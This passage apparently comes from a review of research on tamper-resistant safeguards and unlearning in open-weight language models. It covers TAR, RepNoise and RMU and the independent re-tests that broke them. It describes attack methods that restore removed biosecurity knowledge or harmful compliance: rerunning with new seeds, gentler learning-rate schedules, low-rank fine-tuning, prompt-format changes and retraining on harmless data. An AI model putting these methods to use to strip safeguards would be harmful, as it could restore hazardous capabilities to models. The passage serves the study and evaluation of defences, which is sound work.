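The recovered share is the attacked model's points above chance divided by the undefended model's 45.5 (70.5 − 25). In the preprint, the attacks left TAR 6.3 points above chance (14%) and RMU 32.7 points above chance (72%). In the ICLR version, the figures are 10.2 points for TAR (22%) and 39.9 points for RMU (88%). These shares include above-chance accuracy the models had before any attack, about 7% for TAR and 14% for RMU in the ICLR version.

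The results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar. In the ICLR version, TAR averaged 27.1% on the chemistry questions after the attacks, compared with 47.8% for the undefended model, and 28.6% on cybersecurity, compared with 46.4%. RMU ended at 46.0% and 42.2%, close to the undefended model's scores. An eight-billion-weight model has limited knowledge of either subject to begin with, so there was less to protect.

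On average, then, TAR did far better than anything it was compared with. But an attacker needs only one success, and the ICLR paper gives the result of every biosecurity attack separately. Of the 26, 18 left TAR at 30% or lower, which is close to chance. The other eight ended between 43% and 68%. The strongest, at 68%, recovered about 95% of the lost score:

(68 − 25) ÷ (70.5 − 25) = 43 ÷ 45.5

This attack and another that reached 62% used low-rank fine-tuning. Two more, at 60% and 61%, used a learning rate that differed from those in the simulated attacks, and the remaining four changed the rule or schedule for updating the weights. The low-rank attacks probably succeeded partly because every simulated attack in TAR's training had updated the full set of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that the method is sensitive to the kinds of attack it trains against.

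TAR was still harder to break than RMU. None of the 26 attacks left RMU below 54%, so an attacker who picked one at random would nearly always have beaten RMU and would usually have failed against TAR. An attacker who could try several, or who preferred low-rank attacks because they take less compute, would have beaten both.

When an attack failed to restore dangerous knowledge, the attacked model usually lost its general knowledge too, while models with other safeguards mostly kept theirs. So a score near 25% after an attack may mean that the attacker broke the whole model, not just that the biology stayed out of reach. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they see keeping the model useful as the attacker's problem. But attackers lose little by breaking the model, since they can start again from the original download with different settings.

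Honest users could run into the same problem. The ICLR paper warns that people who fine-tune a TAR model must keep anything like the forget set out of their data, or the model may perform badly. A clinic that trained on its own notes about infectious diseases might be at some risk. The developers did show that fine-tuning on a distant subject works. After training on economics texts, the biosecurity model's score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

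### What the protection cost

TAR made the model noticeably worse at other subjects. The developers measured general knowledge with MMLU, leaving out the subjects close to the one they were restricting. When they restricted biosecurity knowledge, the score fell from 67.3% to 54.9% in the preprint and to 54.7% in the ICLR version, a loss of about 30% of the model's margin above chance. RMU lowered the same model's score by 1.5 points.

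More than half of the MMLU loss came from the first stage, Random Mapping, which lowered the score to 59.7%. The tamper-resistance training lowered it by another five points. Random Mapping by itself gave little protection, as the model's biosecurity score rose from 27.3% to an average of 59.4% after the attacks in the preprint.

The developers then tested TAR without its first stage, and the two versions of their paper report different results. In the preprint, the model without it scored 46.9% after the attacks, against 31.3% for full TAR, and Tamirisa and colleagues called the first stage important for strong tamper-resistance. In the ICLR version, the scores were almost the same, at 35.5% and 35.2%. The first stage now helped by lowering the score before any attack, which was 47.3% without it, and the developers revised the text accordingly.

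A defender can keep more of a model's general ability by accepting weaker protection. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the model kept an MMLU score of 62.5%, but in the preprint the attacks brought its biosecurity score back to 40.8%, a recovered share of 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues compare this trade-off to the one in image recognition, where models that resist manipulated pictures tend to be less accurate on ordinary ones. The ICLR version dropped the word "modest" for the loss and gave its average over the three subjects, 10.6 points.

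### Refusal

TAR can also protect refusals, at least in principle. The developers replaced the entropy loss with one that rewards the model for still favoring a refusal over a harmful answer after a simulated attack, and ran the outer loop 100 times. To test this, they fine-tuned the model on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, using five variants of the attack. They then measured how often a standard set of jailbreak prompts succeeded.

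| Model | Harmful answers before attack | Harmful answers after attack | Conversation score before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| RepNoise (on Llama 2) | 18.8% | 74.5% | 6.2 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

The improvement after the attack was under nine points, and the model still gave a harmful answer to nearly two thirds of the prompts. Before tampering, the TAR model was more than twice as likely as the ordinary one to answer a harmful prompt. The developers wrote that they did not prioritise this because they were aiming at behaviour after tampering. But most people who download a model never change its weights, so the TAR model gave them a weaker safeguard than the ordinary one.

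After these attacks, Rosati and colleagues' RepNoise model gave slightly more harmful answers than an ordinary refusal-trained model did. The comparison is imperfect, since RepNoise ran on Llama 2 and the ordinary model was Llama 3, but the result is hard to reconcile with the very low scores that Rosati and colleagues reported. The attack data came from a different collection, and they had already said that their defence could fail in that situation.

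The developers of TAR did not explain why refusals were so much harder to protect than gaps in knowledge. A likely reason is that a model can be useless at virology and still be a good assistant, whereas a model that refuses harmful requests must still understand them and write fluent replies, so training can't just push its predictions towards random guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues do note that the loss they used for refusal doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat and high the way entropy does.

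### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The claim that the developers made for TAR shrank between the two versions of the paper.

| | Preprint, September 2024 | ICLR version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that the safeguard survives, according to the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Biosecurity attacks | 28 | 26 |
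| Length of those attacks | 26 of 1,000 steps, 2 of 5,000 steps | all 500 steps |
| Low-rank attacks among them | 2 | 2 |

The developers dropped the two 5,000-step attacks, which had used dangerous text that TAR never saw in training and were the preprint's strongest evidence of durability. They halved the length of all the other attacks. They kept the two low-rank attacks, which TAR did not withstand according to the preprint, so they did not improve their average by removing known failures.

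Tamirisa and colleagues explain the change in an appendix. Qi, Wei and colleagues had re-tested TAR and found that its resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data. The developers then found a fault in widely used data-loading software, which had been replacing their chosen random seeds with a default seed. As a result, their test attacks had used only data orders that had already occurred in TAR's training. After fixing the fault, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different seeds. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, then the runs diverged. For the ICLR version, they ran each attack with three seeds and reported the average.

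They found a second error in the harmless data they had used to preserve general ability. It contained a good deal of material from the forget set, so the training had been teaching the model some of what it was supposed to lose. This made it possible to extract the knowledge through prompts alone. They cleaned the data and trained new models, and the weakness went away.

Because the ICLR version uses new models as well as new attacks, comparing the two sets of averages does not show how attack length affects a single model. RMU's average rose seven points even though the attacks were half as long. TAR still led RMU by a wide margin in both versions, so the correction reduced how long the protection lasts much more than it reduced TAR's advantage over older methods.

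The wording about tractability became more cautious too, and the abstract now claimed only that "progress on tamper-resistance is possible". The wording about low-rank fine-tuning became less cautious. The preprint said that TAR was "currently not robust" to such attacks, while the ICLR paper describes "varying robustness". The newer wording is fair across subjects, since these attacks brought the chemistry score back to only 38% and 32% and the cybersecurity score to 36% and 34%. The older wording was more accurate for biosecurity, where the score returned to 68% and 62%.

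The ICLR version kept the forecast that later work could easily fix the known gaps, and extended it to the unfamiliar learning rates as well as low-rank fine-tuning. The forecast rests on a single patching experiment. Early versions of TAR had failed against attacks that combined harmless and dangerous data, so the developers added an attack of that type to the simulations. In the preprint, the patch lowered the average score after all attacks from 50.2% to 31.3%. In the ICLR version, the improvement was about half as large, from 44.9% to 35.2%. The patch worked well against the attacks it was meant for, lowering the score after them from 58.7% to 29.7%. But those attacks still updated the full set of weights, as TAR's other simulated attacks did, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the same remedy would work against low-rank fine-tuning.

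## Independent re-runs of the developers' experiments

Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton University and Google ran the re-tests that led Tamirisa and colleagues to shorten their claim. They posted their results in December 2024 and presented them at ICLR in 2025. The group downloaded the protected models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had released, attacked them, and compared the scores with the published ones. They picked these two methods because both teams had stated which attacker they were defending against and where they expected their defense to fail.

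### A test on the developers' own terms

Both teams had claimed protection only against fine-tuning, so breaking the safeguards another way, such as by deleting weights, would not have contradicted them. The group therefore used only fine-tuning attacks and ran the central experiments with the developers' own attack settings. For RepNoise, it also stayed within the learning rates that Rosati and colleagues had tested, because they had already warned that higher rates broke the defence. Against TAR, it ran 1,000 training steps, while the preprint had claimed resistance to up to 5,000.

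The group's comparison with the TL-15 safe rating shows why this is fair. The 15-minute rating covers only common burglary tools, so it is still correct if a tester blows the door off with explosives. But if a tester opens the door in ten minutes with a crowbar, the rating is wrong, and the manufacturer can't reply that the test was too harsh.

The group also checked whether its results came simply from using more compute than the developers. By its rough estimate, the original attacks on RepNoise took between 9 × 10¹⁵ and 9 × 10¹⁶ computing operations, and its new ones took 3 to 4 × 10¹⁶. The original attacks on TAR took 4 to 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. One of the two new attacks took about as many, and the other, which used harmless text, took nearly three times as many as the largest original attack. Even that is about one 40-millionth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 1047 would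 have begun to cover a model.

The developers released two TAR models, both versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 with restricted biosecurity knowledge. They published the second on 14 October 2024, after removing the stray biology data from the retain set. At the developers' request, Qi, Wei and colleagues used this corrected model for most of their tests. They did not test TAR's protection of refusals, because the developers had reported only a marginal benefit. They could not test the chemistry and cybersecurity versions, because the developers had not released them.

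### Repeating the same attack

Rosati and colleagues had attacked RepNoise with code that fed in the harmful examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most probable next word, so the attack gave the same score on every run. Qi, Wei and colleagues kept the same model, code, data and scoring classifier, and changed only the order of the examples, by shuffling them. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

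With the shuffling off, the re-runs reproduced the published scores. With it on, the published scores still lay within the range of the five runs, but the range was wide. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended Llama 2 after the same attack.

They did the same with three of the 28 attacks from the TAR preprint. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Those figures, too, fell within the range of the new runs. But each of the three attacks reached more than 60% in its best run, on a test where the undefended model scores about 71%. That is a recovered share of more than three quarters:

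(60 − 25) ÷ (71.1 − 25) = 35 ÷ 46.1 ≈ 76%

The developers had reported their results accurately, but results varied by chance between runs, and theirs came from a single run or from a few runs that a software fault had made alike.

How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can draw again. Suppose that an attack on some protected model succeeds in only one run out of five. Someone who reports the average will describe a safeguard that usually holds. Someone who runs the attack ten times will succeed at least once with a probability of

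1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

and will need five runs on average to get the first success. In this made-up case the safeguard multiplies the attacker's computing bill by five, which is something, but a fine-tuning run on a model of this size is cheap. The attacker should also have little trouble telling a failed run from a good one. When an attack on TAR fails, the model usually loses its general knowledge as well, as Tamirisa and colleagues found, and a model in that state is easy to spot.

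### Better-made attacks

The developers of both methods wrote their own fine-tuning code for the attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attacks with a standard public training library that many people have used and corrected over the years. With this library, attacks on RepNoise succeeded more often and more consistently, and the protected model ended up as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more consistent and generally more successful.

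Part of the explanation for RepNoise is a mistake in how the original code measured error. It should have counted only the model's answers, but it also counted the questions and the blank filler that pads short examples to a common length. An attack that partly trains the model to predict filler is probably weaker than it looks, so a defence that survives it has passed an easier test than its developers intended.

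The group found a second fault in the RepNoise experiments. Of the questions in the test set, 75.3% also appeared in the data that Rosati and colleagues had used to train the defence and to attack it. The overlap could have favoured either the defence or the attack, since both had used test questions in training. The group therefore built new sets with no overlap: up to 4,986 harmful examples for the attack, and 699 questions in 14 categories for the test. It took them from the same family of questions as before, because Rosati and colleagues had claimed protection only against data similar to their own. Even without the overlap, the protected and unprotected models showed no significant difference after the attack.

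For TAR, the group also took one of the developers' own attacks, which succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and changed only how the size of the updates varied during training. The new version consistently restored most of the biosecurity score, and worked even better with the standard library. Qi, Wei and colleagues also confirmed the developers' own report that TAR failed against low-rank fine-tuning, and objected that this failure had so little effect on the preprint's claims. Low-rank fine-tuning is an ordinary tool, and if the developers' stated attacker may use it, a defence that fails against it does not meet their own standard.

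I think most security engineers would say the altered schedule was still within the developers' threat model, since the preprint described an attacker who could fine-tune freely within a computing budget, and changing the schedule takes no extra compute. This question doesn't affect the seed experiments, which used the developers' exact attacks.

### Why some attacks on TAR failed

Qi, Wei and colleagues wanted to know why TAR resisted some fine-tuning. At each training step, the software computes the gradient, which determines how to change the weights to reduce the model's error fastest. A very large gradient can change the weights a lot in one step. During attacks on the TAR model, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and the model's error rose sharply at the same time. The group suspected that the weights had changed so much that the model broke, and that the attacker was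 then trying to teach biology to a broken model.

If that is right, a gentler start should defeat the defence. With the altered schedule, the early jump mostly disappeared, the error fell smoothly to about zero over the rest of the run, and the biosecurity score came back. The main text of the paper says only that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on" the instability, but an appendix calls it the key reason that TAR hinders an attacker.

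The developers had described the same behaviour differently, saying that TAR moves the model to a state where the attacker's error stays high for hundreds of steps. They took this long plateau as a sign that the training had worked as designed. Both descriptions fit the attacks that failed. They differ on what happens to an attacker who starts more carefully, and the developers' own later results favour the critics on this point. Among the 26 biosecurity attacks in the ICLR version of Tamirisa and colleagues' paper, one left the model at 25%. Another, which differed only in its schedule of update sizes, reached 53%, and a third, which differed only in its learning rate, reached 60%.

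The diagnosis also explains why a failed attack on TAR tends to wipe out the model's general knowledge along with its knowledge of biology. It suggests that TAR disrupts fine-tuning near the starting point rather than removing the model's ability, which makes the safeguard much easier to get around once someone has found the disruption.

Researchers had seen this pattern before in image recognition, where they spent years on defences against pictures altered to fool a classifier. Qi, Wei and colleagues point out that many such defences appeared at leading conferences and then failed against slightly modified attacks, and that this still happens regularly. Nicholas Carlini, a member of the group, broke several of them. The group concludes that a tester should study how a particular defence works and design an attack for it, as a real attacker would, instead of running a fixed list of attacks.

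### Recovery from harmless data

The group then tested whether the training had removed any knowledge. If it had, further training on text that doesn't cover the subject could not bring that knowledge back.

For RepNoise, the group fine-tuned the model on two sets of 100 harmless examples. In one, the assistant took on a new identity and answered ordinary questions. The other came from a public collection of everyday instructions, and earlier researchers had selected it because such examples tend to damage safety training. After fine-tuning on either set, the model largely regained its willingness to answer harmful questions, on three tests and over five runs each.

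This result counts against Rosati and colleagues' explanation that RepNoise works by "removing information about harmful representations", because 100 harmless examples could hardly have restored that information. It does not count against their claim that RepNoise resists harmful fine-tuning, because they limited that claim to data like their own.

For TAR, fine-tuning on the developers' retain set alone with the gentler schedule largely restored the biosecurity score, whichever training code the group used. Tamirisa and colleagues had included fine-tuning on the same text among their own 26 attacks, with half as many steps and without the gentler start, and the score had stayed at 24%. Their attack evidently did not fail because of the choice of text.

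One reason to be careful with the TAR result is that the retain set is closer in subject to the forget set than economics or cookery would be. The developers took the biology-related part of a large public text collection and had another language model label each passage as cellular biology or not. The 7,558 passages labelled as cellular biology became the forget set, and the other 42,426 became the retain set. The labeller may have left some relevant biology in the retain set by mistake, and a model could have relearned a little from it.

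Mislabelled biology can't explain everything, though. The model's scores had also fallen on the chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, which this version of TAR was not meant to restrict, and in some runs fine-tuning on the biology texts brought those scores back too. Biology passages don't teach cybersecurity, so it is more likely that TAR had disturbed the model in a general way that almost any steady training helped to undo.

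### Low scores that depended on the prompt

The first TAR model had a problem that an attacker could exploit without any training. The usual WMDP test gives a model a bare question with four options and checks which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. The first model scored 24.0% on this test, slightly below chance.

Llama 3 is a chat model, however, and people normally use it through software that puts each message in a fixed format. Qi, Wei and colleagues asked the same questions in that format. The model now replied in sentences, so they had GPT-4o, and separately human readers, identify the option each reply chose. Replies that chose none of the four counted as wrong. The model consistently scored above 45%, recovering about 44% of the score that the training had supposedly removed.

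An even smaller change had a similar effect. Adding only the marker that opens a text raised the first model's score from 24.0% to 39.8%, with the bare question and the letter-counting method unchanged.

The developers blamed the contaminated retain set, and their corrected model did not have this weakness. Its score stayed between 24.3% and 28.1% across four combinations of format and marker, and the group independently confirmed that the jump was gone. Still, the first model had been public for some time with a near-perfect score on the standard test, which could not have revealed the problem. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest trying several reasonable formats before claiming that a model has unlearned something, but they admit that no tester can try them all.

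Qi, Wei and colleagues had gone further in the introduction to their December 2024 preprint, writing that WMDP accuracy can sometimes be uncorrelated with whether a model has truly unlearned the knowledge. They left that sentence out of the introduction to the ICLR version. The weaker statement is easier to defend because a high score after a change of format proves that the knowledge is still there, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is gone.

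### What an average can hide

The preprint's headline figure for TAR was an average over 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that 20 of these were versions of one approach on one dataset, with different learning rates, update rules and so on. The other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 attacks used low-rank fine-tuning, and those were the two that beat the defence. If the developers had tried ten low-rank attacks and ten fewer of the others, the same model's average would have been much worse.

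Tamirisa and colleagues later published in the ICLR version the results for each of the 26 attacks, so readers can see how much the choice of summary matters. The undefended model scores 70.5%.

| Way of summarising the same 26 biosecurity results | Score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Median attack | 25.5% | 1% |
| Average of all 26, as published | 35.2% | 22% |
| Low-rank and full fine-tuning weighted equally | about 49% | about 52% |
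| Strongest attack | 68% | 95% |

These figures are all correct. The median describes the typical result of trying one attack picked at random from the list. The equal weighting treats low-rank fine-tuning as one of two kinds of tool rather than as two of the 26 attacks listed. The last row is the relevant one for security, because an attacker who has read the paper will start with the attack that worked.

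An average can still help estimate the risk of accidents, but only if the cases resemble what ordinary users do. A list made up mostly of attacks on a biology forget set does not resemble ordinary use.

### Damage to the rest of the model

The developers had measured general ability mainly with MMLU. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran the protected models on a wider set of tests. Because the TAR models were sensitive to prompt format, they tried two formats for each test and reported the better result.

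| Test | Undefended Llama 3 | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
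| Conversation score, out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The corrected model could hardly do arithmetic, which has no obvious connection with biological weapons. The sample answers rule out formatting errors as the main explanation, although the scoring requires a final answer in a set format and a model could fail by ignoring it even if its sums were right. When asked how much a woman earns from selling her ducks' eggs, the corrected model began a sentence in English and then produced fragments of code and foreign words.

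Most of this did not show up in MMLU scores because MMLU only tests which of four letters the model assigns the highest probability, whereas people use these models to write.

The group also wrote a test of harmless biology, with GPT-4o drafting 100 basic questions and people checking that none had any bearing on weapons. To the question "What is microbiology?", the corrected model replied with a string of unconnected fragments in several languages. To put a number on this, the group measured perplexity, which is

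exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that a second language model, here the older GPT-2, gives to each successive word. A perplexity of 4 means that GPT-2 was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, and garbled text gets a high value. The undefended model's answers came out at 3.8, the first TAR model's at 5.0 and the corrected model's at 16.4. In the other three prompt formats, the corrected model's answers ranged from 45 to 92. Perplexity measures fluency and not accuracy, but answers like these are no use to a biology student either way.

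The first model still retained too much of the dangerous material, and the correction left the second unable to discuss ordinary biology.

Besides making the model worse at maths, TAR weakened its refusals, even when no one changed its weights afterwards. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 fine-tuning experiment, which include requests for help with fraud, the corrected TAR model gave fully harmful answers to 18.8%, compared with 4.3% for the undefended model. On a second test with 450 requests, the rate was 32.2% with TAR and 22.2% without it. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that the extra training undid some of the model's earlier safety training, as harmless fine-tuning did in 2023.

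### Concessions on both sides

Qi, Wei and colleagues did not rule out better versions of these methods, and they credit both teams with an early attempt at a hard problem. They also want the research to succeed. If open models keep getting more capable and nobody can protect them, they expect that governments may restrict or ban them, which they would consider a loss. A durable safeguard would also be useful for closed models, since thieves can steal their weights.

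The study covers only two methods on two small models, and only four of TAR's original 28 attacks. It did not run the same five-run test on RMU or any other older method, so it does not show whether TAR is still better than they are, as the developers' comparison indicates. Nor did it address, as it notes in a footnote, whether a defence that makes attacks harder for the average attacker is worth having. In the abstract on the conference's website, Qi, Wei and colleagues caution against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state", a conclusion that fits what they had shown.

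Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the main finding when they scaled back their claim, and they thanked several of their critics by name. They still present TAR's resistance to roughly 500 steps in every repeated run as real generalisation, because its simulated attacks were much shorter. In their revised limitations section, they write that tamper-resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but "can eventually be circumvented", and that it should supplement other protections.

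The developers followed only some of the critics' advice on testing. They now repeat each attack but publish the average of the runs, although Qi, Wei and colleagues had asked for the worst one. The 26 attacks also leave out the one with the gentler start, which had beaten the corrected model most reliably.

The revised claim is closer to a burglary rating for a safe than the original was, because it names a shorter time, but it is still hard to say which tools it covers. A TL-15 rating is useful to a shopkeeper because a burglar with ordinary tools can't easily get explosives. Whether TAR resists an attack for 500 steps depends on the learning rate and schedule, which an attacker can change by editing a line of a configuration file.

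## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is still in the model

Training on harmless text restored much of what TAR and RepNoise had suppressed, which suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Other studies focused on this kind of evidence, mostly for ordinary unlearning methods such as RMU.

These tests are based on the idea that unrelated training should not bring back knowledge that unlearning has removed, and that relearning it should take about as long as it would for a model never trained on the subject. By this reasoning, a model that recovers the knowledge more easily must have kept some of it.

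Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine a second world in which it is 1949, and a model trained there. If unlearning removes the answer, nobody could tell from the weights afterwards which world a model came from. In symbols,

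I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training, U is the unlearning procedure and I is mutual information. Nobody can train a second model for every question, so in practice researchers look for signs that the condition fails.

### The Harry Potter model

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books, using text in which generic content replaced the series' names and terms. They had GPT-4 grade how familiar each model's writing seemed with the books, and the fine-tuned model scored 77% lower than the original.

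Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, suspected that the familiarity score overstated how much the model had forgotten about Harry Potter. A model scores high by using the vocabulary of the series, which the training had taught it to avoid. So they asked trivia questions instead. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and nearly as well on questions with two options. Linear probes recovered the right answers to the easy questions as accurately from its activations as from the original's. The unlearned model had also become less familiar with related subjects it was not meant to forget, such as English mythology.

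They also fine-tuned the model on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, its familiarity score came close to the original model's. This is weaker evidence than the trivia, because the excerpts themselves teach the model about Harry Potter. A better test would use training data that could not supply the answers.

### Ten examples from the retain set

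Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried to meet that requirement. Three of the six also took part in the later re-tests of TAR and RepNoise. The team used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by RMU's developers and trained two more versions themselves. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of answers from the forget set. The other, a comparison for the two unlearning methods, used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train refusals, to make the model decline questions on the forbidden subjects.

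Each model was then fine-tuned on ten examples from the retain set, which by design does not overlap with the forget set. The original Zephyr scores 64.4% on the biosecurity part of WMDP and 58.1% on MMLU.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity before attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Recovered share | 93% | 70% | 81% |
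| After editing activations only | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| MMLU before attack | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Ten passages cannot teach a model enough biology to answer several hundred more questions about dangerous pathogens. The RMU model also recovered a larger share of its lost score than the refusal-trained model did. The activation edits are even clearer evidence that the RMU model still had the knowledge, because they restored its full score without changing its weights.

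These results explain why RMU did so well in its developers' tests. Li and colleagues had trained probes on the unlearned model's activations and found almost nothing. Łucki and colleagues got a similar result when they read answers off the activations layer by layer, where RMU's highest score was 31.8%. RMU's training scrambles the activations on dangerous text, but the weights still hold the knowledge, and a little further training stops the scrambling. Li and colleagues' automated search for a jailbreak prompt had also failed, but Łucki and colleagues raised the score to 53.9% with a search adapted to RMU.

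The prompts that raised the RMU model's multiple-choice score most did not necessarily restore its ability to converse. Some prompts did get it to hold a conversation again, but its answers on the test subjects were often wrong and overconfident.

NPO was the most robust, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. It also lowered MMLU by six points. A thousand retain-set examples were enough to restore the full score of all three models.

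### Independent facts

The retain set is also biology, so some of it may overlap with the test by accident. Deeb and Roger, working at Redwood Research, designed a test that avoids this problem by using facts that are unrelated to one another. They collect such facts that a model knows and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They run the unlearning method on both groups, retrain the model on T alone, and test it on V.

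Suppose a model is asked for the years of 100 events, with four choices per question. Two of the events, taken from Deeb and Roger's collection, are Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 and the release of *Pac-Man* in 1980. The model gets 90 questions right before unlearning and 28 afterwards, which is close to guessing. A tester then retrains the model on 80 of the facts and asks it about the other 20.

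Suppose a model that scores near chance on 100 unlearned facts is retrained on 80 of them, then tested on the other 20 with four-option questions. The facts are unrelated, so relearning some should not help the model work out the others. Knowing when Juan Carlos took the throne, for example, does not help anyone date *Pac-Man*. If the model had lost all 100 facts, it would relearn the 80 and guess at the 20, getting about five right. If it gets 17 right, the extra answers must come from the weights, which held them even while the model was scoring near chance, because the probability of guessing at least 17 correctly is about one in 30 million. The retraining presumably undid a general habit of not answering such questions. Unlearning had created that habit for all 100 facts together, so undoing it for the 80 also undid it for the 20.

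This test works only if the facts in T and V are independent, so Deeb and Roger built one dataset by pairing random names with random birth years. A model that had never seen these birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, near the 25% expected from guessing. They also cut the WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity from 3,260 to 785 by removing any that resembled another question.

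Most of the experiments used the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 and three unlearning methods: RMU, training that raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set (gradient difference), and training on wrong answers. Each test put 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger measured a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

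In the example, if the original model gets 18 of the 20 right after retraining, the recovery rate is 17 ÷ 18, or 94%. Unlike the recovered share, the rate does not subtract chance, so guessing alone would produce a rate of 5 ÷ 18, or 28%.

For facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning did little damage to the rest of the model. If the original model scores between 70% and 90%, a rate of 88% means a recovered share of a little over 80%. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining on T brought back most of the facts in V. RepNoise's developers supplied a protected model, and after a wider search over training settings, the attack recovered as much from it as from the original.

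The results were different for the random birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%, which is not much better than guessing. In an earlier version of the experiment, some names had appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack had recovered the facts. Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them, and the result changed. So the test can favour an unlearning method, and a small flaw in the data can change the result.

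The birthdays result matters for other research because many unlearning experiments also teach a model invented facts and then remove them. Deeb and Roger warned that this may overestimate how well unlearning works on pretrained knowledge, which is where the dangerous material would be. They had only one such dataset, but *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that models handling both images and text also forgot pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge, averaged over eight unlearning methods.

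A low score on V would not prove that a method had removed the knowledge, since it might have hidden each fact separately, so that recovering one would leave the others hidden. To see how fine-grained the hiding would have to be, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some birthdays while still reporting others of the same kind. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it back to 83%. The test also covers only facts, because nobody can divide a skill such as writing computer code into independent halves. Helping someone make a weapon probably depends on such skills as well as on facts.

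### How fast knowledge returns

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how quickly unlearned knowledge could be recovered across a much wider range of methods. They applied eight unlearning methods to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 and saved eight versions of each model during training, which made 65 models with the addition of the TAR model released by its developers. They ran 11 attacks on each model, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or activations. Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, was a co-author.

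The table covers five of the eight methods. Representation rerouting and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) are newer than RMU. The unprotected model scores 70% on biosecurity and 7.8 out of 10 on conversation.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 71% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 89% | 7.1 |
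| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 24% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting would have seemed almost perfect if tested with prompts alone. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack for 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning for testing closed models as well, as a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might achieve.

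The fine-tuning attacks each used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some attacks trained on Wikipedia text and the others on biology papers, in some cases from the forget set, so the design is less strict than Deeb and Roger's in ruling out that the attacks taught the model the knowledge instead of recovering it. But 128 passages could hardly teach a model most of what it needs for a test of 1,273 questions.

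TAR was the exception, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points. That fits Qi, Wei and colleagues' finding that TAR disrupts the beginning of an attack, since these attacks were very short. Che and colleagues considered the resistance "unremarkable" because their TAR models often struggled with basic fluency, which leaves little for an attacker to recover. Their conversation score of 1.2 is far below the 5.3 that Qi, Wei and colleagues gave the corrected release, so the two groups' tests are probably not comparable, but both found serious damage.

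### What newer methods have changed

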